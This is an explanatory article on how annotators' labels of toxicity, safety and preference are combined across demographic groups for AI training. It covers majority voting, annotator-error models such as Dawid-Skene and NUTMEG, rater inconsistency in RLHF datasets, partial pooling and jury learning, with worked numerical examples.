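# Whose preferences AI training data encode when feedback is combined across demographic groups

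## How many people's judgements become one label

Many AI systems learn what counts as toxic, unsafe or helpful from annotators, people who label, rate or compare items such as comments, images or pairs of chatbot responses. Developers use these judgements to train or test models. Annotators often disagree, and on questions of offence or safety some of the disagreement correlates with age, race, religion or country. Most training methods need one answer per item, so the developer applies an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgements into one label, score or choice. Whose preferences the model encodes depends on that rule and on who the annotators are.

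*SimBench* (2025) reproduces a harmless-looking conversation in which a user assures a chatbot that they are fine, and the chatbot says it is glad, then remarks that the user doesn't have to talk to it. Annotators judge whether that last remark is unsafe for any reason, answering yes, no or unsure. Questions from this collection have 72 answers each on average. A dataset that keeps all of a question's answers has disaggregated labels, while one that keeps only the answer most annotators chose has a majority label.

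Most published datasets keep only the combined label. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes more detailed forms of release. A dataset can include the percentage of annotators who chose each label, each annotator's own labels under an anonymous identifier, or those labels together with the annotator's sociodemographic attributes, such as age, gender, race, education or country. Researchers need these attributes to compare subgroups, meaning annotators who share an attribute value or a combination of values, and to build models that predict how a given group would judge an item.

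The usual aggregation rule is majority voting, which *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) still describes as standard practice. When two labels tie, the developer can discard the item or ask one more annotator, as *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) explains. Some projects require a supermajority. Other rules average numerical ratings, give more weight to annotators who seem more reliable, or send disputed items to an expert, who is often one of the study's own authors. Majority voting is cheap and works well where a right answer exists. If the annotators are equally reliable, usually right, and make mistakes at random, their mistakes tend to cancel out. When the question is whether something is offensive, majority voting still treats the outvoted annotators as mistaken.

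Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how well majority labels matched each annotator's own labels, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When annotators marked whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of the 82 scored below 0.3. In a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators, White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37. That gap is statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26), and the same test found no significant difference by gender or politics. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) calls majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination, a stronger general claim than these numbers support. The harm depends on how much the groups disagree and how many annotators come from each.

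Language models also learn from pairwise preference data, which records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator thought was better. Comparing responses is easier than writing an ideal answer, but the choices cover only the responses that people saw. Developers therefore use them to train a reward model, which scores a response to a prompt, so that the responses people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the full sequence for GPT-3, in which a reward model trained on people's comparisons scores the language model's new responses, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. This aggregates people's judgements without a vote, because a single score per response has to fit everybody's choices, including the ones that conflict. *The Past, Present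 and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers on learning from human feedback and found it still unclear how to collect and use that feedback without bias, especially where preferences are subjective.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 annotators, 80 from group A and 20 from group B, read the same comment. In group A, 20 people (25%) find it offensive. In group B, 18 people (90%) do. Altogether, 38 of the 100 annotators find it offensive, so the majority label is "not offensive".

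If the two groups get equal weight, the average of 25% and 90% is 57.5%, and the label changes to "offensive" even though nobody has changed their mind about the comment. Using only group B's judgements gives 90%.

Real projects rarely ask 100 people, so draw five annotators at random and treat the draws as independent, as if the pool were very large. The chance that all five come from group A is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Each draw has a 38% chance of producing an "offensive" vote, so the chance of three or more such votes is

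10 × 0.38³ × 0.62² + 5 × 0.38⁴ × 0.62 + 0.38⁵ ≈ 0.28.

A majority says "offensive" in about 28% of panels, and the result depends a great deal on who turned up:

| Members of group B on the panel | Share of panels | Chance that the majority says "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% |
| 1 | 41% | 24% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 or more | 6% | 85% |

Two panels drawn separately would give this comment different labels about 41% of the time, so a model trained on such labels learns in large part from the luck of the draw. Hiring more annotators reduces this randomness. With panels of 25, the chance of an "offensive" majority drops to about 11%. But larger panels drawn in the same proportions also outvote group B more consistently. The pool's own majority would flip only if group B made up more than about 38% of it.

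The example has three choices buried in it, and it is easy to make all of them by default.

One factor is who is in the annotator pool. In this example, the 80/20 split determined the majority label before anyone applied an aggregation rule. In practice, the split often depends on who signs up on a crowdsourcing platform. If recruitment misses a group entirely, there are no votes from that group to reweight afterwards.

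Giving each person one vote is already a way of weighting votes. If group A has four times as many people as group B, weighting the groups equally gives each member of B four times the influence of each member of A. This is tolerable when group B has 20 people but alarming when it has one or two, because one person's mood can then count as the view of the whole group. Survey statisticians use a more principled method, weighting respondents so that the sample matches a population on known characteristics. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies this idea to annotators by repeating some annotations in the training data. For offensive language, models trained on unrepresentative pools did worse, and the repetition improved their calibration (the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) without new annotators. For hate speech,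 which was rare in the data, the benefit was harder to assess.

Someone has to choose the reference population, the people whose judgements the model is supposed to match. If the developer wants to represent a public that is 80% A and 20% B, the right estimate is 38%. For a forum with equal numbers of each, it is 57.5%. If the comment insults group B and the developer wants to know how its targets take it, the answer is 90%. Arithmetic can't determine which population to use, so *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes pooling annotators as a normative choice as well as a technical one. The 50% cut-off is also a convention. A platform that acts on any comment that a third of its users find offensive would act on this one with the original pool and weights.

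### Four datasets that keep the separate judgements

Much of the evidence on group disagreement comes from four datasets. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) gathered toxicity ratings of social media comments. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected two sets of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected judgements from people around the world about offensive comments. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, which covers offensiveness, politeness, email rewriting and reading comprehension.

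| Dataset | Collected by | Items | Annotators | Judgements per item | Main recorded attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity ratings | Kumar and colleagues | 107,620 comments | 17,280 (US) | 5 | Gender, age, race or ethnicity, LGBTQ+ identity, education, politics, religion, parenthood, experience of toxic content |
| DICES-990 | Aroyo and colleagues | 990 conversations | 173 (US and India) | 60–70 | Country, gender, age group, race or ethnicity, education |
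| DICES-350 | Aroyo and colleagues | 350 conversations | 123 (US), 104 after quality checks | 123, or 104 after checks | Gender, age group, race or ethnicity, education |
| D3CODE | Davani and colleagues | 4,554 comments | 4,309 (21 countries) | At least 24 | Region, gender, age, socio-economic status, moral values |
| POPQUORN | Pei and Jurgens | 7,647 texts | 1,484 (US) | 1.6 to 8.7 on average, by task | Gender, race, age, education, occupation |

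The Kumar dataset is by far the largest and has the fewest ratings per item. The team chose five ratings after a pilot in which ten people rated each comment. After five ratings, 78% of comments were within 10% of their ten-person average. The pilot was a sensible test of whether five ratings recover the pool's average, but it didn't test whether they recover any subgroup's, and the table of panels above suggests they often won't. The annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks; 40% were aged 25 to 34 and 3% were 65 or over. They disagreed at least somewhat on 85% of comments, though this figure is inflated because the team deliberately oversampled the kinds of comments that had divided people in an earlier pilot. The team used the median rating as each comment's score after finding that the maximum often reflected a single outlier.

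*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) treated the same data as an "implicit jury" and calculated that it was 74% White. Online moderators were then asked to choose their own twelve-person juries. Their juries were far more mixed, and changed the outcome on 14% of items. Those verdicts came from a model's predictions of how each annotator would vote, so the 14% is a rough estimate of how much the default composition affected outcomes.

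DICES takes the opposite approach, with few conversations and many annotators for each. Most annotation tasks use three to five people per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues. For DICES-350, they aimed to recruit equal numbers of people from twelve groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. Equal recruitment weights these groups differently from their shares of the US population, so a raw majority in this dataset is not an estimate of what the US public thinks. The conversations are also adversarial, meaning that people were trying to provoke the chatbot into saying something bad. Each annotator's answers are themselves combined into an overall verdict, which is "unsafe" if the annotator answers "yes" to any of 16 detailed safety questions.

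In-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened on 4%. Demographic subgroups also lean towards caution, at least in part. Oesterling and colleagues fitted simple rule-based models to DICES labels and found that for most demographic groups the rules picked out conversations that the group considered unsafe and the majority labelled safe. However, their rules can only move a verdict towards "unsafe", so the method could not find a group that is more relaxed than the majority.

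D3CODE is the only one of the four with annotators from around the world. Davani and colleagues recruited at least 500 people in each of eight regions and set quotas for gender and age, partly because people over 50 take part less in crowdsourcing. Each participant rated 40 English-language comments and filled in a questionnaire on moral values such as care, loyalty and purity. One comment complaining about transgender athletes was labelled offensive in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania, but not in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian cultural sphere or the Sinosphere (China and its neighbours). A company that hired annotators in only one region might never have discovered this disagreement. However, the comment was among the most divisive in the set, and the design guaranteed only three annotators per region for each comment, so one changed vote could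 change a region's label.

POPQUORN's annotator pool matches the US population by sex, age and race. For its offensiveness task, 262 annotators re-rated 1,500 Reddit comments from an older dataset called Ruddit. The old scores correlated at 0.66 with the average rating of White annotators but at only about 0.4 with those of Black and Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens infer that White annotators probably produced most of the old scores. They may well be right, but noise could also explain part of the gap. Because the pool mirrors the country, most of the nine or so ratings per comment come from White annotators, and the Black or Asian average may rest on one or two people. Averages of so few ratings are noisier, which lowers their correlation with other scores.

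Users of a dataset also cannot weight ratings by an attribute that raters were never asked about. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five sets of ratings, including DICES-350 and two parts of POPQUORN, and the only attributes common to all five were age, gender, race and education. Davani and colleagues left out caste, which matters in some regions but means little in others, and did not ask about sexual orientation because the information is sensitive.

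## When disagreement is error and when it is a difference of perspective

A vote count doesn't record why people voted as they did. Suppose five annotators are asked whether the comment "You people never change" is offensive, and three say no and two say yes. The two may have been clicking quickly and misread it. They may have taken "you people" to mean an ethnic group while the other three pictured the fans of a football club, or they may have been unsure whether "offensive" meant offensive to them or to somebody else. Or they may belong to a group that has long heard the phrase used as an insult, in which case they understood the comment and would give the same answer if asked again.

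The same 3–2 split could therefore come from mistakes and inattention, from ambiguity in the item or the instructions, or from stable differences between people. A developer would want to remove mistakes, clear up ambiguity by adding context or rewriting the question, and keep the stable differences. In practice these sources overlap. Xu and Jurgens point out that an ambiguous text can divide people along group lines because their backgrounds lead them to different readings. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" as a neutral name for such disagreement, including cases where several answers are plausible.

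Asking people for their reasons is of limited help. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) collected annotators' explanations for their judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. Their reasons for disagreeing only weakly matched those linguists had proposed (0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement). In about 13% of the data, people gave the same label for different readings of the text, so a text can be ambiguous even when people agree on its label.

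### One true label per item

The classical statistical treatment of annotator error, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), gives a method for estimating the error rates of people compiling patient records when the correct answers are unknown. Its model assumes that every item has one true label and that, for each true label, each annotator has a fixed probability of giving each possible answer. A table of these probabilities is called the annotator's confusion matrix.

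At the start, both the true labels and the confusion matrices are unknown. The algorithm begins with a guess at the labels, for instance from the votes, and uses it to estimate everyone's error rates. It then uses the error rates to revise the labels, and repeats until the numbers settle. The revision step is Bayes' rule:

P(true label is k, given the answers) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(y₁ | k) × θ₂(y₂ | k) × …

Here πₖ is the share of items whose true label is k, and θⱼ(yⱼ | k) is the probability that annotator j labels such an item yⱼ.

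In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) work through a case where accounting for each annotator's error rates overturns a majority vote. Category 1 covers 20% of items and category 2 covers 80%. Two annotators answer 1 and one answers 2. But the first two often answer 1 when the truth is 2 (40% and 30% of the time), while the third rarely answers 2 when the truth is 1 (10%). Multiplying each category's prevalence by the probabilities of the three answers gives 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.0768 for category 2, so the probability of category 2 is 89%. If the question has a right answer, this method improves on counting votes.

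Suppose 80 annotators from group A and 20 from group B all label the same 100 comments, and nobody makes a mistake. All the annotators agree that 20 comments are offensive and 50 are harmless. The other 30 offend only group B. Because the model allows one true label per comment, the best fit treats group A's labels as correct on those 30, which attributes errors to 20 annotators instead of 80. Each member of group B then appears to have wrongly flagged 30 of 80 harmless comments.

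The conventional quality score, given in *CROWDLAB* (2022), uses an annotator's confusion matrix to average their chance of being right over the possible true labels. Members of A score 100%. Members of B score (50/80 + 20/20) / 2, or about 81%. A member of A who labeled three in every eight comments by coin toss would also score about 81%. A project that drops everyone below 85% would lose all of group B.

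The full matrix offers a clue that group B isn't guessing at random, because its "errors" all go in the same direction and fall on the same 30 comments. This pattern violates the assumption in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) that annotators err independently of one another once the true label is fixed. But the model can only use group B's answers as evidence about a label that group A has in effect decided.

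### NUTMEG: one true label per group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, relax the assumption of a single truth. Their model still estimates how competent each annotator is, but measures competence against the annotator's own subgroup. It describes the production of labels as follows:

1. Each subgroup has its own true label for each item. Before any data come in, all labels are equally likely.
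2. Each annotator has a competence, the probability of answering an item in earnest.
3. An annotator who answers in earnest always gives the subgroup's true label.
4. Otherwise the annotator "spams", answering from a personal habit such as mostly clicking "no", which may hit the right label by luck.

Fitting the model means finding the group labels and competences that best explain the answers. In the example above, the model would assign two labels to each of the 30 contested comments and would not rate anyone as incompetent.

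Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the true labels. They created 150 annotators, split 80/20 between a majority and a minority, and gave each of 500 items five labels. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often annotators spammed. As disagreement rose, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model and three related methods got worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of annotator competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes one truth per item. However, NUTMEG overestimated disagreement when it was rare and underestimated it when it was very common.

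NUTMEG still needs many labels per item to estimate a small minority's answers accurately. With 10% spam and groups that disagreed on a fifth of items, it reached 92% accuracy for a minority of 30% from five labels per item, but it would need more than 15 for a minority of 10%. When the minority is 10%, 59% of randomly drawn five-person panels contain nobody from the group. The 92% is also less impressive than it looks, because using the majority's true labels for the minority would already be right 80% of the time.

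The simulations follow NUTMEG's assumptions, so the test on real data matters more. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on the politeness and offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN and compared their predictions with the answers of new annotators. For politeness, classifiers trained on labels cleaned by NUTMEG predicted those answers better than classifiers trained on majority labels, MACE's labels or the raw answers. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another. Ivey and colleagues think annotators' disagreements about offensiveness were not systematic by subgroup. For instance, some people object to vulgar words in a friendly comment, and others let an unkind comment pass as sarcasm.

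That result points to the model's weakest assumption, that all attentive members of a subgroup agree. Suppose 20 of the 80 people in group A sincerely found a comment offensive and the other 60 did not. NUTMEG would have to classify those 20 people's answers as spam. It protects a minority that the developer has named and recorded, but it treats dissent within each group as error, as Dawid and Skene's model did with group B's answers.

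### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

Whether a dissenting answer is a mistake also depends on what the developer asked for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which invites personal judgement, from prescriptive annotation, which tells people to apply a written rule. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a platform training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

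When annotators apply a written rule, disagreement means someone misapplied it or the rule has a gap. The developer can retrain the annotator or rewrite the guidelines, and Dawid and Skene's model is a reasonable tool for finding the errors. When annotators give a personal view, an honest answer can't be wrong. They can still misread or misclick, but these mistakes are hard to find because there is no correct label to check against.

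Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions affect agreement among annotators. They split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and agreed little (a kappa of 0.20). Another applied detailed guidelines and had a kappa of 0.78. A control group, given only a short definition, judged whether each post met "the criteria for hate speech" and had a kappa of 0.15.

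The control group is the worrying one, because a lot of annotation works this way. The wording implies a standard, but people apply their own opinions, and the developer may then treat their differences as errors. Detailed guidelines fix that, but the label then encodes the preferences of whoever wrote them. The 0.78 shows that people can follow the same rule, but it doesn't measure whether the rule is good. Outsiders can at least read the guidelines and object.

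### The same person, asked twice

Descriptive annotation assumes that annotators have a view to report. One way to check this is to ask them again later. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items from each of four tasks, then label the same items again two weeks later.

| Task | Two annotators agree | The same annotator agrees two weeks later |
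|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People contradicted their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time, and agreed with those answers only 7.5 percentage points more often than with another person's. No individual was consistent on more than 81.5% of items. However, the study is small, and Abercrombie and colleagues chose items that had divided earlier annotators, so people probably contradict themselves less often on ordinary items. A single answer is also more reliable than the rate of self-contradiction suggests. If someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 85% of the time and departs from it at random, two of their answers will match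 only about 74% of the time.

These people did not necessarily feel unsure, because someone can be definite about one answer today and equally definite about the opposite two weeks later. When *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let annotators choose several labels for whether one sentence follows from another, they chose just one in 83% of responses.

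Abercrombie and colleagues reasoned that asking people to label the same items more than once could help separate the sources of disagreement. If people disagree with each other but stick to their own answers, the item is subjective, and if they also contradict themselves, it is ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but their categories had no significant relationship with the measured consistency. The experts also hardly agreed with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. The idea may be wrong, or the experts' categories may have been too noisy to test it.

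### Whether a label records a preference at all

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research to criticize reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's ratings and comparisons. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Some had no opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

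Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets, PRISM (ratings of chatbot responses) and PluriHarms (ratings of how harmful a prompt is), both scored out of 100. In PRISM they found 44 cases where the same annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to an identical prompt and response from the same model. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes (ratings that express no real preference), 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts of a confused or careless rating, and 1 as a real but unsettled view. Because these cases were selected for inconsistency, the counts can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also depended partly on the content being rated. The coders counted a large swing on a greeting as a non-attitude because they could think of no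 preference it might express.

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the consistency check compared each annotator's ratings of similar prompts. The reported result was that 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (36%) differed by at least 15 points. This figure overstates inconsistency, because four of the seven prompt pairs differed in substance, and in about 106 of the 240 cases the annotator rated the worse request as more harmful, as one would hope. The three pairs that differed only in wording are better evidence. In those, 16.7% of rating pairs were more than 30 points apart. One annotator rated one version of a request to override a reactor's safety systems 100 and the other 0.

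Ghafouri and colleagues' most consequential claim is that inconsistent annotators tend to rate prompts as less harmful. The more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The paper reports that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Its more detailed account gives 17 flipped prompts when only the consistent half votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half does. But annotators counted as inconsistent if their ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, varied a lot relative to their usual spread. Someone who carefully distinguished mild from serious privacy violations would look inconsistent by this measure. The result may partly show that people who make finer distinctions are more permissive.

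Other experiments also suggest that stated preferences are easy to change. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that changing people's beliefs about what an AI agent can do changed which behaviour they preferred. The second finding is a reason not to dismiss every shift as noise, since people can sensibly prefer different behaviour after learning what the agent can do.

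A developer who treats every label as a settled preference will get some things wrong, even with a very large dataset. Suppose 90% of one group and 25% of another would usually call a comment offensive, but a random 15% of all answers are reversed. The recorded shares will be about 78% and 33%, however many people answer. The gap shrinks from 65 points to about 46, so unstable answers make the groups look more alike than they are. The problem is worse when modeling one individual, because there is often only one answer per item to learn from.

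Dropping inconsistent annotators changes whose preferences count. In PluriHarms, it would leave a stricter pool of annotators. Demographics explained little of who was inconsistent, so nothing suggests that the filter would remove one group in particular, but the analysis included only 97 annotators and could have missed a modest effect. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, it is still unclear whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

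Repeating items to measure annotators' consistency is cheap. By one estimate, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats can reveal people who answer at random, but not that one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Both will pass every consistency check, and the reward model will learn from their answers as if they had answered the same question.

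## Predicting how a given group would judge an item

Most items never get a label from every group. New comments have no labels, and small panels often include nobody from a minority group. If no member of group B has read a comment, a developer can only predict how the group would judge it.

A subgroup-conditioned label model predicts how a person would judge an item, given that person's attributes or values. For a group g, it estimates p(y | x, g), the probability that a randomly chosen member of g gives label y to item x. In the earlier example of 80 people from group A and 20 from group B, p(offensive | comment, A) is 25% and p(offensive | comment, B) is 90%. An ordinary classifier doesn't condition on g, so it estimates p(y | x) for whatever mixture of people labelled the training data.

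With a probability for each group, the developer can work out the answer for any mixture of groups:

p(y | x) = w_A × p(y | x, A) + w_B × p(y | x, B)

Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 38%, and equal weights give 57.5%, as before. The developer can change the reference population after training, without hiring anyone. But developers mostly reweight to give small groups more influence, and those are the groups the model has the least data on.

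### How much to borrow from everyone else

Suppose three of the four group members who rated a comment called it offensive, compared with 38% of all annotators. Using only the group's ratings, which statisticians call no pooling, gives a 75% probability that a member would call the comment offensive. Full pooling ignores group membership and uses 38%. Partial pooling estimates each group's probability partly from its own data and partly from everyone else's, so the result falls between the two.

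Extreme averages from small samples are partly luck, so pulling them towards the middle usually makes them more accurate. A tutorial for the statistics software Stan illustrates this with baseball, using 18 players' first 45 turns at bat in the 1970 season to predict how well they would hit afterwards. The top four had hit safely 33% to 40% of the time, and all did worse over the rest of the season, while the bottom three, at 16% to 20%, all did better.

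A simple way to do the pulling is to treat the overall rate as a number of extra votes. If k of n group members said "offensive", the overall rate is r, and the prior counts as m votes, then

estimate = (k + m × r) / (n + m).

Let the prior count as ten votes. At a rate of 38%, that adds 3.8 votes for "offensive" and 6.2 against, so three out of four becomes (3 + 3.8) / (4 + 10), or 49%. The same calculation for larger and smaller groups gives:

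| Members who rated the comment | Said "offensive" | Group's own average | Weight on the group's own data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 9% | 44% |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 29% | 49% |
| 40 | 30 | 75% | 80% | 68% |
| 400 | 300 | 75% | 98% | 74% |

Estimates for smaller groups are pulled further towards the majority view. Three quarters of both groups found the comment offensive, but the estimate drops by 26 points for the group of four and by one point for the group of 400. With a 50% cut-off, the four-person group's verdict also flips to "not offensive", which is the majority's view. This is statistically reasonable, because four people are weak evidence. But if many small groups really do see things differently, the errors don't cancel out, because they all lean towards the majority.

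The figure of ten votes is made up for this example. A hierarchical model, the usual tool for partial pooling, uses the data to estimate how strong the pull towards the prior should be, and the pull is weaker when the groups differ more. The developer can also change the prior. The 38% mostly reflects group A's opinion. If the prior is the equally weighted 57.5% instead, three out of four becomes 62.5%, and the verdict is "offensive" again.

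Bayesian versions of these models also show how uncertain an estimate is. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) fitted partially pooled multilevel models to safety ratings of chatbot conversations. For Latino annotators in a category recorded as "Other", the estimated effect was close to zero, with an interval from −3.8 to 3.1. The model gave a probability of about 51% that the effect had the right sign. Most neural networks would output a single number for this group without showing this uncertainty.

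Neural networks pool annotators' judgments by sharing parameters between annotators instead of adding votes. Xu and Jurgens surveyed more than 110 papers on annotator disagreement and found that most methods, including the most successful ones, now pool partially. The designs differ mainly in what they share between annotators and what they keep separate.

### A separate output for each annotator

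Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tried all three kinds of pooling on the same 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. At least three of 18 annotators had marked each post as hate speech or not. Every design started from BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers.

Full pooling used one model trained on majority labels. No pooling used 18 models, each trained on one annotator's labels, and took a vote among their predictions. Partial pooling used one shared network with 18 small output layers, or heads, each of which predicted one annotator's label. Training on a label from annotator 7 adjusts head 7 and the shared network. All the annotators therefore influence how the network represents a post, while each head learns one annotator's threshold for applying a label.

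| Design | Pooling | F1 score on the majority label | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | Full | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| 18 separate models | None | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared network with 18 heads | Partial | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

(The F1 score combines how many of the flagged posts were hateful with how many of the hateful posts the model flagged; 100 is perfect.)

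Separate models did worst, presumably because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train one. The heads did better than the first model even at predicting the majority label, which the first model had been trained on directly. So a developer who only wants the majority label may still get better results by predicting each annotator's label and then counting the votes, though the gain was a modest two points on one dataset.

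The variance of the 18 heads' predictions tracked disagreement among annotators better than standard measures of model confidence did. It averaged 0.049 when the model's majority verdict was right and 0.170 when it was wrong, out of a maximum of 0.25. A platform could send high-variance posts to human moderators.

But each head needs plenty of labels. On a second dataset, in which 82 annotators marked emotions in Reddit comments, the heads beat the majority-label model on only two of six emotions. Twenty-nine annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data, and because the emotions were rare, some heads had no positive examples to learn from. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues then dropped those 29 people, even though the method is meant to keep everyone's judgement. Without them, the heads did better than the majority-label model on four of the six emotions, though the ranges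 of scores still largely overlapped.

In Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, this design would need 17,280 heads, most of them trained on only about 20 ratings. It also has no head for anyone outside the dataset. To estimate p(y | x, g), the developer has to average the heads of the group's members in the dataset and assume that they are typical of the group.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces the number of models by clustering annotators who tend to agree with one another. Its cluster-based designs outperformed both training on majority labels and training one model per annotator. The clusters are based on annotators' behaviour, so the method needs no demographic data, but a developer can't use it to predict a named group's judgments unless a cluster happens to match that group.

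### Juries of simulated annotators

Jury learning (Gordon et al., 2022) handles sparse labels by adapting a method from film recommendation. Each customer of a streaming service rates only a few films, but the service can predict their other ratings by learning how customers resemble one another. Jury learning treats annotators like customers and comments like films, but it must also predict ratings for new comments that nobody has rated.

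It represents the text, the individual annotator and each group the annotator belongs to as embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers in which similar things get similar values. The text embedding comes from a language model trained on tweets. A network combines the embeddings to predict the annotator's toxicity rating, from 0 to 4. A group's embedding is learned from the ratings of all its members, while the annotator's embedding captures how that person differs from the group. This is partial pooling again, since the prediction for an annotator with few ratings depends mostly on the group embeddings.

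To get a verdict on a comment:

1. The developer describes who should fill each of twelve seats, for instance "Black woman" or "conservative".
2. The program draws annotators from the dataset who fit the descriptions.
3. The model predicts each juror's rating, and the program averages the twelve.
4. The program repeats this with 100 freshly drawn juries and takes the median of their averages as the verdict.

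The last step addresses the chance variation in selection that made small panels erratic in the worked example. The spread across the 100 juries also shows the developer how much the verdict depends on which members of a group were selected. Gordon and colleagues chose to simulate individuals because using a single simulated opinion for each group would risk the ecological fallacy, which is inferring what an individual thinks from their group's average.

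The make-up of a conditional jury depends on the comment's text. In one example, six seats stay fixed and the other six go to women if a post contains "#metoo", or to Black jurors if it contains "#blm".

A counterfactual jury is the smallest change in seats that would reverse the verdict. If pₖ is the number of seats that group k has now and pₖ* the number it would have in the new jury, the program minimises

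Σₖ (pₖ − pₖ*)²

while keeping twelve seats and requiring the average rating to cross the cut-off, which is 1 ("slightly toxic"). Suppose ten jurors come from a group with a predicted rating of 0.6 and two from a group with a predicted rating of 2.0. The average is 0.83, so the comment passes. Moving one seat to the second group raises the average to 0.95, and moving two raises it to 1.07, which makes the comment toxic. A user whose post came down could reasonably complain about a verdict that hangs on two seats out of twelve.

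Gordon and colleagues measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's actual rating. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, had an error of 0.90. The error fell to 0.81 for a version of the jury model that used only annotators' groups, and to 0.61 for the full model, which also used each annotator's identity. So about a third of the improvement came from group membership and the rest from individual identity.

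The standard classifier was also much worse for Black annotators than for anyone else:

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of annotators | 817 | 1,774 | 424 | 9,087 |
| Error of the standard classifier | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Error of jury learning | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Jury learning nearly closed that gap. The Hispanic group, the smallest of the four, had the lowest error, so pooling did not obviously harm small groups here. However, these errors come from the full model, which could learn each annotator's habits from that person's other ratings, so they are weaker evidence of how well it would predict the judgments of group members who never labelled anything.

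Errors on individuals also test p(y | x, g) only indirectly. Suppose three quarters of a group rate a comment 0 and the rest rate it 4. A model that correctly predicts the group's average of 1 still has a mean absolute error of 1.5. The group-only model's 0.81 could therefore come from poor estimates of groups or from good estimates of groups whose members disagree. Telling these apart would require many members of one group to rate the same comment, and five ratings per comment are too few. Gordon and colleagues came closest with a set of 550 comments that had ten ratings each. Jury learning's predicted average was off by 0.27, against 0.41 for the standard classifier, but the jury learning model was given the identities of the ten raters.

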